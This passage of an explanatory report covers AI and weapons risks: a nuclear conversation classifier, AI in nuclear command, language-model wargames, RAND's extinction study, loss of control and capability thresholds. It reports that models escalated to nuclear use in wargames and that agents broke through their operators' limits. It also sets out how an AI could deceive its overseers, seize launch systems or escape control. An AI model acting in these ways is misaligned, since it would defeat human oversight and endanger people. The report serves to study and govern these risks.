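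The radiological plans did meet the threshold. Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and hospitals and industry use such material routinely. The result fits the idea that information matters more when the material is easier to get, though the study did not test that explanation. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that it no longer exceeded the threshold. Amazon was testing its own product, but it published an unflattering result. The study assessed only written plans, and its nuclear scenario ended with smuggling, so it provides no evidence about whether AI can help someone build a nuclear device.

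### Why companies cannot fully test their own models

Testing whether a model could help design a weapon is much harder. The US Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it. An AI company's staff therefore usually can't know which answers would be dangerous, and officials who do know can't tell them. The Frontier Model Forum says companies without realistic information about threats struggle to design tests or to decide what result should worry them.

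The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for American nuclear weapons, has the knowledge needed to assess this risk. In April 2024 it began assessing Anthropic's models, and its staff spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude in a secure environment. Anthropic's account of the work doesn't include what they found about the models, so the public can't tell how much Claude would help a weapons designer. The lack of published findings is not evidence that the danger is small.

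### The classifier for nuclear conversations

The partnership also produced a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported its launch on 21 August 2025. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that it could legally share, and Anthropic used the list to build the classifier. To avoid using customers' conversations, Anthropic wrote artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and they repeated the process to improve the classifier.

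In that test the classifier caught 94.8% of the conversations about nuclear weapons development and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These three figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test conversations were worrying, a much larger share than in ordinary use. If there were about 300 in total, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations could easily make no mistakes on 80. If such a classifier monitored 10,000 harmless conversations and 10 worrying ones, it would raise about 200 false alarms and catch nine or ten real cases, so only about one flag in twenty would be real.

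The classifier did produce false alarms once Anthropic began using it on a share of real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing current affairs. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but testers who ask deliberately alarming questions are easier to catch than a careful state programme. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other companies, but people can run open-weight models on their own computers without a classifier.

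### The gap between companies and governments

In their essay *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that AI companies and their advisers concentrate too much on one scenario, a lone terrorist who makes a pandemic virus. They say states and terrorist groups get too little attention, as do chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that don't spread between people. Good results on virus tests are little evidence about these other dangers, because the technical steps are different. Companies also lack secret intelligence about who wants such weapons, while governments lack the companies' knowledge of their models and of suspicious users. They propose partnerships between security-cleared people from both sides.

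They mention nuclear weapons only as one item in a list, but Anthropic's work with the NNSA is a small example of what they want. Bajema and Zarka also worry that the focus on biology draws attention away from nuclear risks. Companies still have a good reason to put pandemic viruses first, because getting the materials is less of a barrier to a biological attack than to a nuclear one.

### How the biological and nuclear barriers compare

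| Barrier | Biological weapon | Nuclear weapon | Where AI could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Living agents can multiply from a small amount, though suppliers can refuse orders | Fissile material comes from large plants, and guards protect it | Can help a buyer find or deceive suppliers, but cannot make fissile material |
| Skill | Practical laboratory skill is a major obstacle | Needs teams of specialists, and key design details are secret | Large gains on written biology tasks but uncertain ones in the laboratory; speeds up nuclear engineering mainly for states with experts |
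| Visibility | Low, because legitimate laboratories use much of the same equipment | High when making fissile material, low when assembling a weapon | Can help conceal purchases, and can help inspectors search images and trade records |
| Cost | Much lower, and falling as biotechnology advances | Very high, mainly because of the plants | Can save research time in both cases, but barely reduces the cost of a nuclear programme |

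## Could AI make nuclear war more likely?

AI cannot make fissile material, but it could affect whether the nine states that have nuclear weapons use them. Most of the concern is about strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first or to fear an imminent attack. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, examines the risks AI poses to command systems and to each side's ability to retaliate, as well as the risks from non-nuclear weapons that use AI. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, think AI is much more likely to contribute to a global catastrophe through nuclear weapons than through autonomous weapons, which they do not expect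 to cause harm on that scale soon.

### How a warning reaches a leader

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) starts with detection. Satellites watch for the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars then track any objects in flight. In the United States, software already does part of this work, while human operators interpret the data and judge whether a threat is real (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). If they believe it is, senior officers brief the country's leader, who can order retaliation.

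A long-range missile can fly between continents in roughly half an hour, and one fired from a nearby submarine can arrive sooner. Officials use part of that time to detect the launch, check the warning and brief the leader, who may then have only minutes to decide. The leader can wait to see whether anything explodes if enough of the country's weapons are sure to survive, but fear of losing them is a reason to launch on the warning alone.

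### False and misread warnings

An AI system could mistake something harmless for an attack because a sensor failed, a rocket launch looked unusual or an adversary fed it deceptive signals. No country has ever launched a large nuclear attack, so developers have to train the software on missile tests, space launches and simulations, which may not resemble a real crisis. If operators accepted a false warning and their country's leader acted on it before anyone found the mistake, a war could start by accident.

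The best reason to doubt that AI would make nuclear war more likely is that false alarms are much older than AI, and people have caught them so far. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a handful of American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real first strike to be far larger. AI would add one more source of error to a system that already has several, and operators could still check its output against other sensors.

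AI could also remove errors. Agahi notes that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other software could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. Technical failures have caused several past nuclear false alarms, so such software would be an improvement.

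Fewer false alarms do not guarantee a lower risk of nuclear war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system produces ten false alarms a year and operators believe one in a thousand. That gives a 1% chance each year that they believe a false alarm. If AI cuts the false alarms to one a year, but operators come to trust the system so much that they believe one in fifty, the yearly chance rises to 2%.

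### Advice that a leader cannot check

Operators and leaders can come to rely on a machine without anyone deciding that they should. If a system summarises more data than a person could read in time and performs well in exercises, officers might gradually stop checking it. In a crisis, its summary might be the only account a leader has time to hear. Researchers call this tendency to defer to a machine automation bias, and Depp and Scharre (2024) warn against it in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*.

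Militaries already use AI in work close to nuclear decisions. The commander of US nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to Strategic Command's mission, where it helps to analyse large streams of data. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, quotes the remark. That doesn't mean that AI recommends launches. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the US-funded broadcaster VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on machine recommendations.

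Sceptics reply that leaders are reluctant to give up control over nuclear launches. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, authoritarian leaders are even less willing than others to delegate major decisions, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. The article cites a study that found decades of automation in nuclear command but no autonomy. This is a strong argument against fears of an automatic launch, but a weaker one against concerns about reliance on AI, because a leader can keep sole authority and still know only what an AI system includes in the briefing.

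Agahi points to the 2026 war of the United States and Israel against Iran, a conventional war in which the US military used AI to identify targets much faster. Agahi cites the strike on a primary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning against acting on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The comparison with nuclear decisions is imperfect, because a president would consider far more than a target list but would also have less time.

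AI could still help by combining radar, satellite and intelligence data quickly enough to give the leader a few more minutes to think. Whether it did would depend on how the military used the time saved, and Kimball fears that faster operations would leave less room for human oversight. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes benefits in planning and in predicting when equipment needs maintenance. Predicting maintenance is probably the safer use, because engineers have time to check the predictions.

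### Finding hidden weapons

Submarines at sea and missiles on trucks let a country retaliate after a surprise attack because they are hard to find. AI could make them easier to find by searching satellite images, radar data and underwater sound for patterns that people miss. A government that thought its hidden weapons were exposed might spread them out, put them on higher alert or plan to launch at the first warning. Its rival could see those steps as preparations for an attack and do the same. Each side would then have less time to decide whether to launch and more reason to fear an attack, even if neither had planned one.

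AI can only analyse what sensors collect, though, and submarines hide in a large and noisy ocean. An attacker would also need to find nearly all the weapons at almost the same moment. Suppose a state has 20 mobile launchers and its rival has a 90% chance of locating each one, independently of the others. The rival's chance of locating all 20 is only about 12%, and on average it would miss two. Even at 99%, there would be an 18% chance of missing at least one, and a single surviving missile could destroy a city. The defending state would meanwhile use decoys and move its launchers more often.

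This makes a successful disarming strike unlikely in the near future, but a state could still feel vulnerable because it can't see its rival's software and may assume the worst. Willis and colleagues at RAND worried instead that a leader might overestimate AI and try to destroy a rival's arsenal. Depp and Scharre point out that AI could also make a state's retaliatory forces more resilient, for example by helping them avoid detection. A state that trusted its forces to survive could wait when a warning was uncertain.

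### Cyber operations that look like an attack

A country preparing a nuclear strike might first try to disable its enemy's command network. An intrusion into that network could therefore look like the start of an attack, even if the intruder only wanted information. AI adds to this risk because an automated hacking system might go further than its operators intended and spread too fast for them to stop it.

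The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarises September 2026 proposals in which American and Chinese experts described a case where one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity. The other country takes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened. Leaders might have minutes to decide whether the other government had ordered the apparent attack.

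Nobody has yet shown in much detail how this would lead to war. Liao, who takes the danger seriously, says there is still a lack of concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or escalates one. States have spied on each other's military networks for decades without a nuclear exchange, and a government that lost contact with some of its forces would still want to check whether missiles were coming. But it would have to do so with some of its own sensors or communications down. AI can also help defenders by detecting an intrusion sooner or showing that a fault was not an attack.

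### Wargames with language models

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how they handle a crisis. In an early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) summarises both studies and objects that such studies usually involve single decisions or very simple rewards, so they can't show how reputations develop over a long crisis.

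Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran a longer game with three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of one of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options were described in words and ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Both sides moved at the same time. Payne also gave moves at the nuclear level a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more extreme, and only the side that made the move knew it was unintended.

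| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached limited nuclear use or beyond | Reached full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14%, all through accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

The wins exclude games in which a model played itself. Full strategic war happened three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The models' mildest move was to return their forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, in about 7% of their choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

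GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without one, it was cautious and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it always used or threatened nuclear weapons at a high level, and it won most of them. Payne attributes the change to time pressure, but acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the two causes are hard to separate.

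### What the 95% figure means

News coverage often reduced the study to the claim that AI used nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported detonations in 20 of 21 matches, while King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), referred to threats.

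Payne's paper uses the 95% figure for two different claims. In one passage, both sides used nuclear signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, in 95% of games. In another, 95% of games "saw tactical nuclear use". The claims are compatible, since each figure can mean 20 of 21 games. GPT-5.2's game against itself never went beyond signalling, which would account for the one game without nuclear use.

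Payne's paper shows that at least one side went at least as far up the escalation scale as limited nuclear use in 20 of 21 games, but not that a model deliberately fired a nuclear weapon in all 20. Payne counted every move at or above limited nuclear use, and two of the options above that point are threats to destroy cities, in which nobody fires a weapon. Claude often stopped at one of these threats, arguing in one game that it showed resolve "without actually using strategic weapons". Some moves also reached limited nuclear use or higher only because of accidents built into the games, which affected 86% of them.

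Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, misreport 95% as the share of games in which at least one side signalled. In Payne's results, at least one side signalled in every game.

### What a simulated leader can show

The game's rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme move gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one. Some of the instructions encouraged escalation more directly. The instructions for one scenario said that the side that struck first would probably survive, and that failing to act first meant "certain destruction". A model that attacks under those instructions is partly following them, and a model that never makes concessions may be avoiding them because they lead to losing under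 the rules.

Payne's game also had no human players, so it can't show that people would have been more careful under the same rules. Human players might act differently because a simulated war kills nobody, and models might too, in ways nobody understands. The percentages are also rough. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

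The experiment is mainly relevant to models that advise human strategists, not to a machine in sole command of nuclear weapons, which no government has proposed. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he added that militaries already use such models as advisers. The most useful result for judging these advisers is that the same model could be cautious in one setting and extremely aggressive in another. A military that tested a model only in calm, open-ended exercises could badly misjudge how it would behave in a crisis with a deadline.

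The choice of model might matter too. In the scenario that encouraged a first strike, Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn of one game. Claude began another game by returning its forces to their starting positions, because its intelligence about the supposed attack was only moderately reliable. Petrov made the same judgement in 1983. Claude became more aggressive later in the game.

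A better test would put human officers through a crisis exercise, let half of them consult a model, and sometimes have the model give wrong advice. It would measure how often the advice changed their decisions, which Payne's game could not do.

### What governments have promised

The American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, describes the agreement as evidence of a growing international consensus that AI must not replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch. Writing in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, Depp and Scharre, who had argued for such a commitment, called it a valuable first step but thought much work remained. The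 agreement covered the launch decision but not the warnings and advice that come before it. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm institute wrote in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

In resolution 80/23 of 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded that, until the world eliminates nuclear weapons, states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications, including systems that use AI. This is broader than the promise made in Lima, because communications and warning systems do much more than carry a launch order. But resolutions of this kind don't legally bind states.

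The vote on the resolution was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. None of the nine nuclear-armed states, the only countries with nuclear command systems, voted in favour. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

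The vote doesn't show that the nuclear powers want machines to control their weapons, since the United States and China had both accepted human control in Lima a year earlier. States that rely on these weapons may have objected to the opening of the resolution, UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. The American delegation also voted against a separate resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5. It said it feared a global regime with centralised control over the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. That concern may also have influenced its vote on 80/23.

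The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which began in September 2026. RSIS considers the resolution a useful platform for continued discussion, but the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes it as limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

*Advancing human control of military AI*, published that September by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, contained more detailed proposals. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wrote that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wanted explicit bans on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

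These ideas address the cyber danger more directly than the Lima agreement did, but neither government had publicly endorsed them when the Straits Times article appeared. Calls to a hotline may also go unanswered. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls during the February 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon. China's bureaucracy may also need days to agree on a response, she says, while an automated cyber exchange could be over much sooner.

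Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

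Bessent's account is broader than the 2024 promise because it isn't limited to nuclear weapons, but it is also much vaguer. He spoke first of "any" military decisions and then only of "major" operations, without defining either. Biden and Xi had wanted people to keep control of the decision, whereas Bessent described people as involved in decisions that AI makes, which would include a person who approves a machine's choice. Without an agreed text, neither side can hold the other to a particular reading.

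### How human control can exist only on paper

The usual phrase for these commitments is that a human must stay "in the loop". In nuclear command, this has historically meant that people check and analyse information from the command system, deal with technical problems and decide whether to launch, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*. The AI uses that Agahi describes, such as verifying launches and finding faulty sensors, would help with the first two jobs. If software took over those two jobs completely, a government could still truthfully say that a person made the launch decision, but that person would be much less able to tell when the information was wrong.

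An AI system might report a 95% chance that an attack is under way and offer the president three ways to retaliate. If the president chose one, a human would have made the decision, as Biden and Xi had agreed, but the software's design would have determined how certain the warning sounded and omitted waiting as an option. A different screen design could list waiting first and show that two of the sensors disagree. Both systems would meet a rule that requires a human decision, even though they could lead to opposite decisions.

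The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states must turn the political principle into operational safeguards. For example, a military could require people to check warnings against sensor data that the AI doesn't process, show leaders how uncertain an assessment is, and always give them the option to wait. It could also run exercises in which the AI is deliberately wrong and record how often officers overrule it. If they almost never do, their presence provides little protection.

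Jiang's shared definition would matter because China and the United States could otherwise use the same words for very different systems. But a definition limited to the moment of launch would leave out much of AI's influence. Kimball worries about AI's role in nuclear planning as well as in decisions. Staff prepare nuclear options years before a crisis, and if they use AI to choose the targets, it will have shaped the president's options even if the president decides without using AI.

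## Could an AI system itself cause a pandemic or a nuclear war?

Besides helping a terrorist or giving a president a false warning, an AI system might start a pandemic or a nuclear war itself, against the wishes of the people who run it. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 RAND study, examined the most extreme case, in which an AI system kills everyone. It found that this would be very hard but could not rule it out.

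### How RAND tested the idea

*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, in Scientific American, describes a study that physical scientist Michael Vermeer proposed and conducted with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because they thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, so they looked for one involving nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate.

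They asked only whether an AI system could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they set aside every smaller catastrophe. Even a pandemic that killed seven billion people would not have refuted their hypothesis.

The nuclear scenario did not refute it either. Even if an AI system could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions could not reach everyone, and there would be too few to contaminate all the farmland. Like RAND (2024), the team thought nuclear winter would probably not cause extinction.

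An AI system might still be able to start a nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, lists three ways this could happen. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or AI could gain unauthorised control of the systems involved.

The pathogen scenario was harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the species. He also thinks a combination of engineered pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI system would have to find and kill them. It would need robots or human helpers for the physical work, and would have to keep running after the people who maintain power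 stations and data centres had died. The team could not determine whether a pathogen attack was a likely route to extinction.

The climate change scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The team thought people could survive ordinary warming from carbon dioxide, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the planet uninhabitable. The researchers called this "a true extinction threat", but found it unclear how AI would help to bring it about. An AI system would have to organise chemical production on a huge scale while hiding it from international monitors.

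### Four things the AI system would need

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI system could cause extinction only if it had the goal of doing so, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to operate without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build such a system, perhaps unintentionally.

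The first requirement is a goal, and the study includes no estimate of how likely an AI system is to have it. The other three are abilities that a system could have to varying degrees. An AI system that could persuade people and control some equipment, but could not survive without maintainers, would fail to cause extinction but might still cause a pandemic.

The team assessed the scenarios mostly one at a time, but warned that combining them would raise the risk of extinction. A less lethal pathogen might be enough if nuclear weapons then struck the places where people survived. A scenario that left only a small population alive could also contribute to extinction, because the survivors would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

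### Would a more capable system need these methods?

Critics object that three researchers can only test the methods they think of. A system much more intelligent than its analysts might find another, just as a strong chess player can beat an opponent who has prepared for only three openings. This objection seriously weakens any claim that AI could never cause extinction. But even a very intelligent system would face some physical limits. It could not create more warheads through reasoning alone, although it might choose a method that doesn't require them.

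An AI system might also not need to kill everyone to take control. Conquerors usually win by convincing people that resistance is pointless. In May 1940, German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam, and most of the Dutch army surrendered within a day, although the country had almost nine million people. An AI system that gained control this way could keep people alive to maintain its power stations and data centres, so it would not need to be able to survive without humans. It would also not need to aim for extinction, at least at first, and if it later did, it could pursue that goal without time pressure.

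This objection removes two of RAND's four requirements, but the other two are still difficult to meet. The AI system would still need to control physical systems and persuade, pay or threaten enough people. It would also have to hold on to power while millions of people looked for a way to disconnect it.

A third objection is that extinction could be a side effect, whereas RAND's team found that all three of its scenarios would require somebody to seek extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a dangerous system need not be hostile. More resources and continued operation could help it with almost any task, so it might harm people while trying to secure them. They add that this doesn't mean every capable system would seek power.

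A stronger claim is that pursuing almost any goal to the extreme would wipe out humanity. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) examines one argument for this claim and lists the properties a model would need to provide evidence about that argument. A simple simulation that lacks any of those properties would not count as evidence either way, whether the simulated AI system does no harm or a lot.

A catastrophe does not require extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The article quotes Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, who has put the probability of doom at 99.99%, and Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, who considers it much less likely than nuclear holocaust. These two would probably disagree under any definition, but closer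 estimates might differ only because people are imagining different outcomes.

### Why concrete scenarios are still useful

An advantage of RAND's approach is that other people can check it. A physicist can recalculate how much soot a nuclear war would produce, and a climate scientist can dispute how much gas would make the planet uninhabitable. By contrast, it is hard to say what evidence could disprove the argument that a superintelligent system would find a way.

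According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), people who worry about a sudden loss of control tend to concentrate on preventing superintelligence or giving it the right goals, and put less work into concrete scenarios and risk models. The paper takes its own example from a fictional story in which a superintelligent system makes biological weapons and builds drones. A RAND team studied a very similar scenario and identified its weak points as the isolated people who would survive and the lack of people to do maintenance.

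Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that a prediction of extinction needs separate evidence for the first failure, its spread, the failure to intervene and the failure to recover. For example, evidence that an AI system can deceive its testers is relevant to the first failure but almost irrelevant to the failure to recover.

The RAND study is therefore good evidence that killing everyone with known weapons would be extremely difficult, but weak evidence about methods nobody has described. It provides no evidence against AI being able to cause a disaster that kills millions of people.

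### How close AI systems are to escaping control

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control would require an AI system with abilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. The report's experts found early signs of these abilities, but not at levels that would make loss of control possible. They finished their work in early 2026, and developers have released more capable models since.

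Experts disagree greatly about how likely this is. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 robot hand experiment, now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026 show that agents can break through their operators' limits while pursuing a task, but not that any agent wanted to cause mass harm or could have resisted a determined effort to stop it.

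Loss of control, as described in the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, can involve one AI system or many, and can begin when people deliberately release a highly autonomous system. A terrorist could therefore cause it on purpose. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) suggests that loss of control would probably happen gradually. An operator might first lose the ability to understand a system, then the ability to correct it, and only later discover that switching it off no longer works.

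Some losses of control would be recoverable. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates "bounded" cases from "strict" ones, in which the harm is extreme and impossible to contain, as with extinction. Governments can prepare for the bounded kind. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a robot insurgency, with AI controlling robots, drones, and water and power supplies. Vermeer co-wrote the report, so his doubts about extinction did not stop him from taking a smaller AI crisis seriously.

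Preparation for such a crisis has barely begun. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that researchers have written extensively about preventing loss of control but very little about what to do afterwards. He proposes plans for containing the system, along with stronger infrastructure and institutions to limit the damage.

### AI dangers that need no weapon

Researchers from the AIxrisks project searched 3,184 documents for complete descriptions of how AI could lead to extinction, irreversible collapse or a lasting dystopia. They found 95 scenarios in 58 works, according to RBC-Ukraine's *95 сценариев катастрофы из-за ИИ*. The scenarios fall into three groups: AI gradually takes control of the future, power passes to a few people, or AI increases people's capacity for destruction. Biological and nuclear weapons fit best in the third group. The researchers warn that the number of scenarios in a group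 does not indicate how likely they are.

Humans could gradually lose influence without any AI rebelling. Suppose a government uses AI to decide welfare claims, later to draft the budget, and eventually to recommend laws. Each step saves money, and ministers can always overrule the software. After thirty years, few officials might know how to do the work, and ministers might approve recommendations that nobody around them can judge. As *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out, people can lose control even if no AI gains it.

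Sienicki and Sienicki would not call this an existential catastrophe unless the loss were permanent. A government that kept some trained staff and the legal right to replace the software could reverse the loss. It is also unclear how anyone would know that the loss had become permanent, since people could remain healthy and even prosperous.

A small group could also use AI to seize power. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI systems and robots did enough of that work, a ruler would have much less to fear from disobedience. The AI would be working as its operators intended, so making it more obedient would not help and could make matters worse. The group would still need a large lead over its rivals, who could use AI too.

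The third danger is the failure of critical systems such as electricity grids, banking and water supplies. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes how people might put highly capable AI in charge of such systems and then lose control of them. The danger is greater if many systems rely on the same software. Suppose, for illustration, that five electricity companies each have a 1% chance of a major failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same year is one in ten billion. If all five depend on the same AI model, and a fault in it would bring them all down, the chance could be as high as 1%.

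Most failures of this kind would be disasters that people recover from. A long blackout across several continents could still become a global catastrophe, because hospitals, water pumps and food deliveries all depend on electricity.

### Is AI risk a branch of weapons policy?

If every AI catastrophe required a pathogen, a warhead or a dangerous gas, governments could reasonably treat AI risk as part of weapons policy and protect people by controlling those things, whoever or whatever tried to use them. Vermeer's recommendations largely follow this logic. He wants fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent warming gases and better pandemic surveillance. His weapons measures would work even if nobody understood the AI system, which is a great advantage. He also supports AI safety research, but opposes shutting down AI development because people value its benefits.

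They would do nothing to stop a government from gradually handing its decisions to software, or a company from using obedient AI to take over a state. Neither case involves forbidden material to guard, and each step might be legal. Preventing either depends mostly on who may delegate which decisions, how power is divided, and whether people can still reverse a change. Shared failures in power grids call for backups and engineering standards. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) lists loss of human control separately from cyberattacks and the misuse of AI for biological weapons.

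In the invented example used earlier to add up the risks, perfect control of pathogens and warheads would cut the total chance of a catastrophe from 7.5% to 2.5%. If the true remaining risk were close to zero, weapons policy would be nearly enough, but nobody has a reliable estimate of it.

Part of the disagreement is about values. Under the narrow definition in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, a permanent loss of human influence would not be existential, because people would survive. Someone who cares only about extinction can therefore leave out outcomes like this. Benjamin Boudreaux, who worked on both the 2024 assessment and the robot exercise, takes nearly the opposite view. He told The Debrief that the existential risk of AI may be that people stop doing anything meaningful and lose their connection to one another.

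## How are AI models tested for weapons risks?

AI companies have written their most detailed safety rules about weapons and cyberattacks, though controlling weapons would not prevent every AI catastrophe. Most of these rules set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer says it will add protections or hold back a model.

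### How a threshold works

A company sets a threshold by choosing a scenario, such as someone with a science degree trying to make a known pathogen, and deciding how much help from a model would be too much. According to *CB Threat Models*, a public set of notes on Anthropic's policy, a model reaches the company's lower threshold, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

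The only direct test of a model's ability to help with an attack would be an attack, so companies collect indirect evidence. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes tests that used virology problems, questions about bioweapons, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, and trials in which people planned how to acquire a weapon. The company also used red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model. Question sets are quick enough to run on every model, but trials and expert reviews are slow. Anthropic skipped the trials and reviews for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, because it was not at the frontier.

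If the evidence suggests that a model has reached the threshold, the company turns on the matching protections. For CB-1, these include classifiers that check conversations in real time and block requests for help with weapons.

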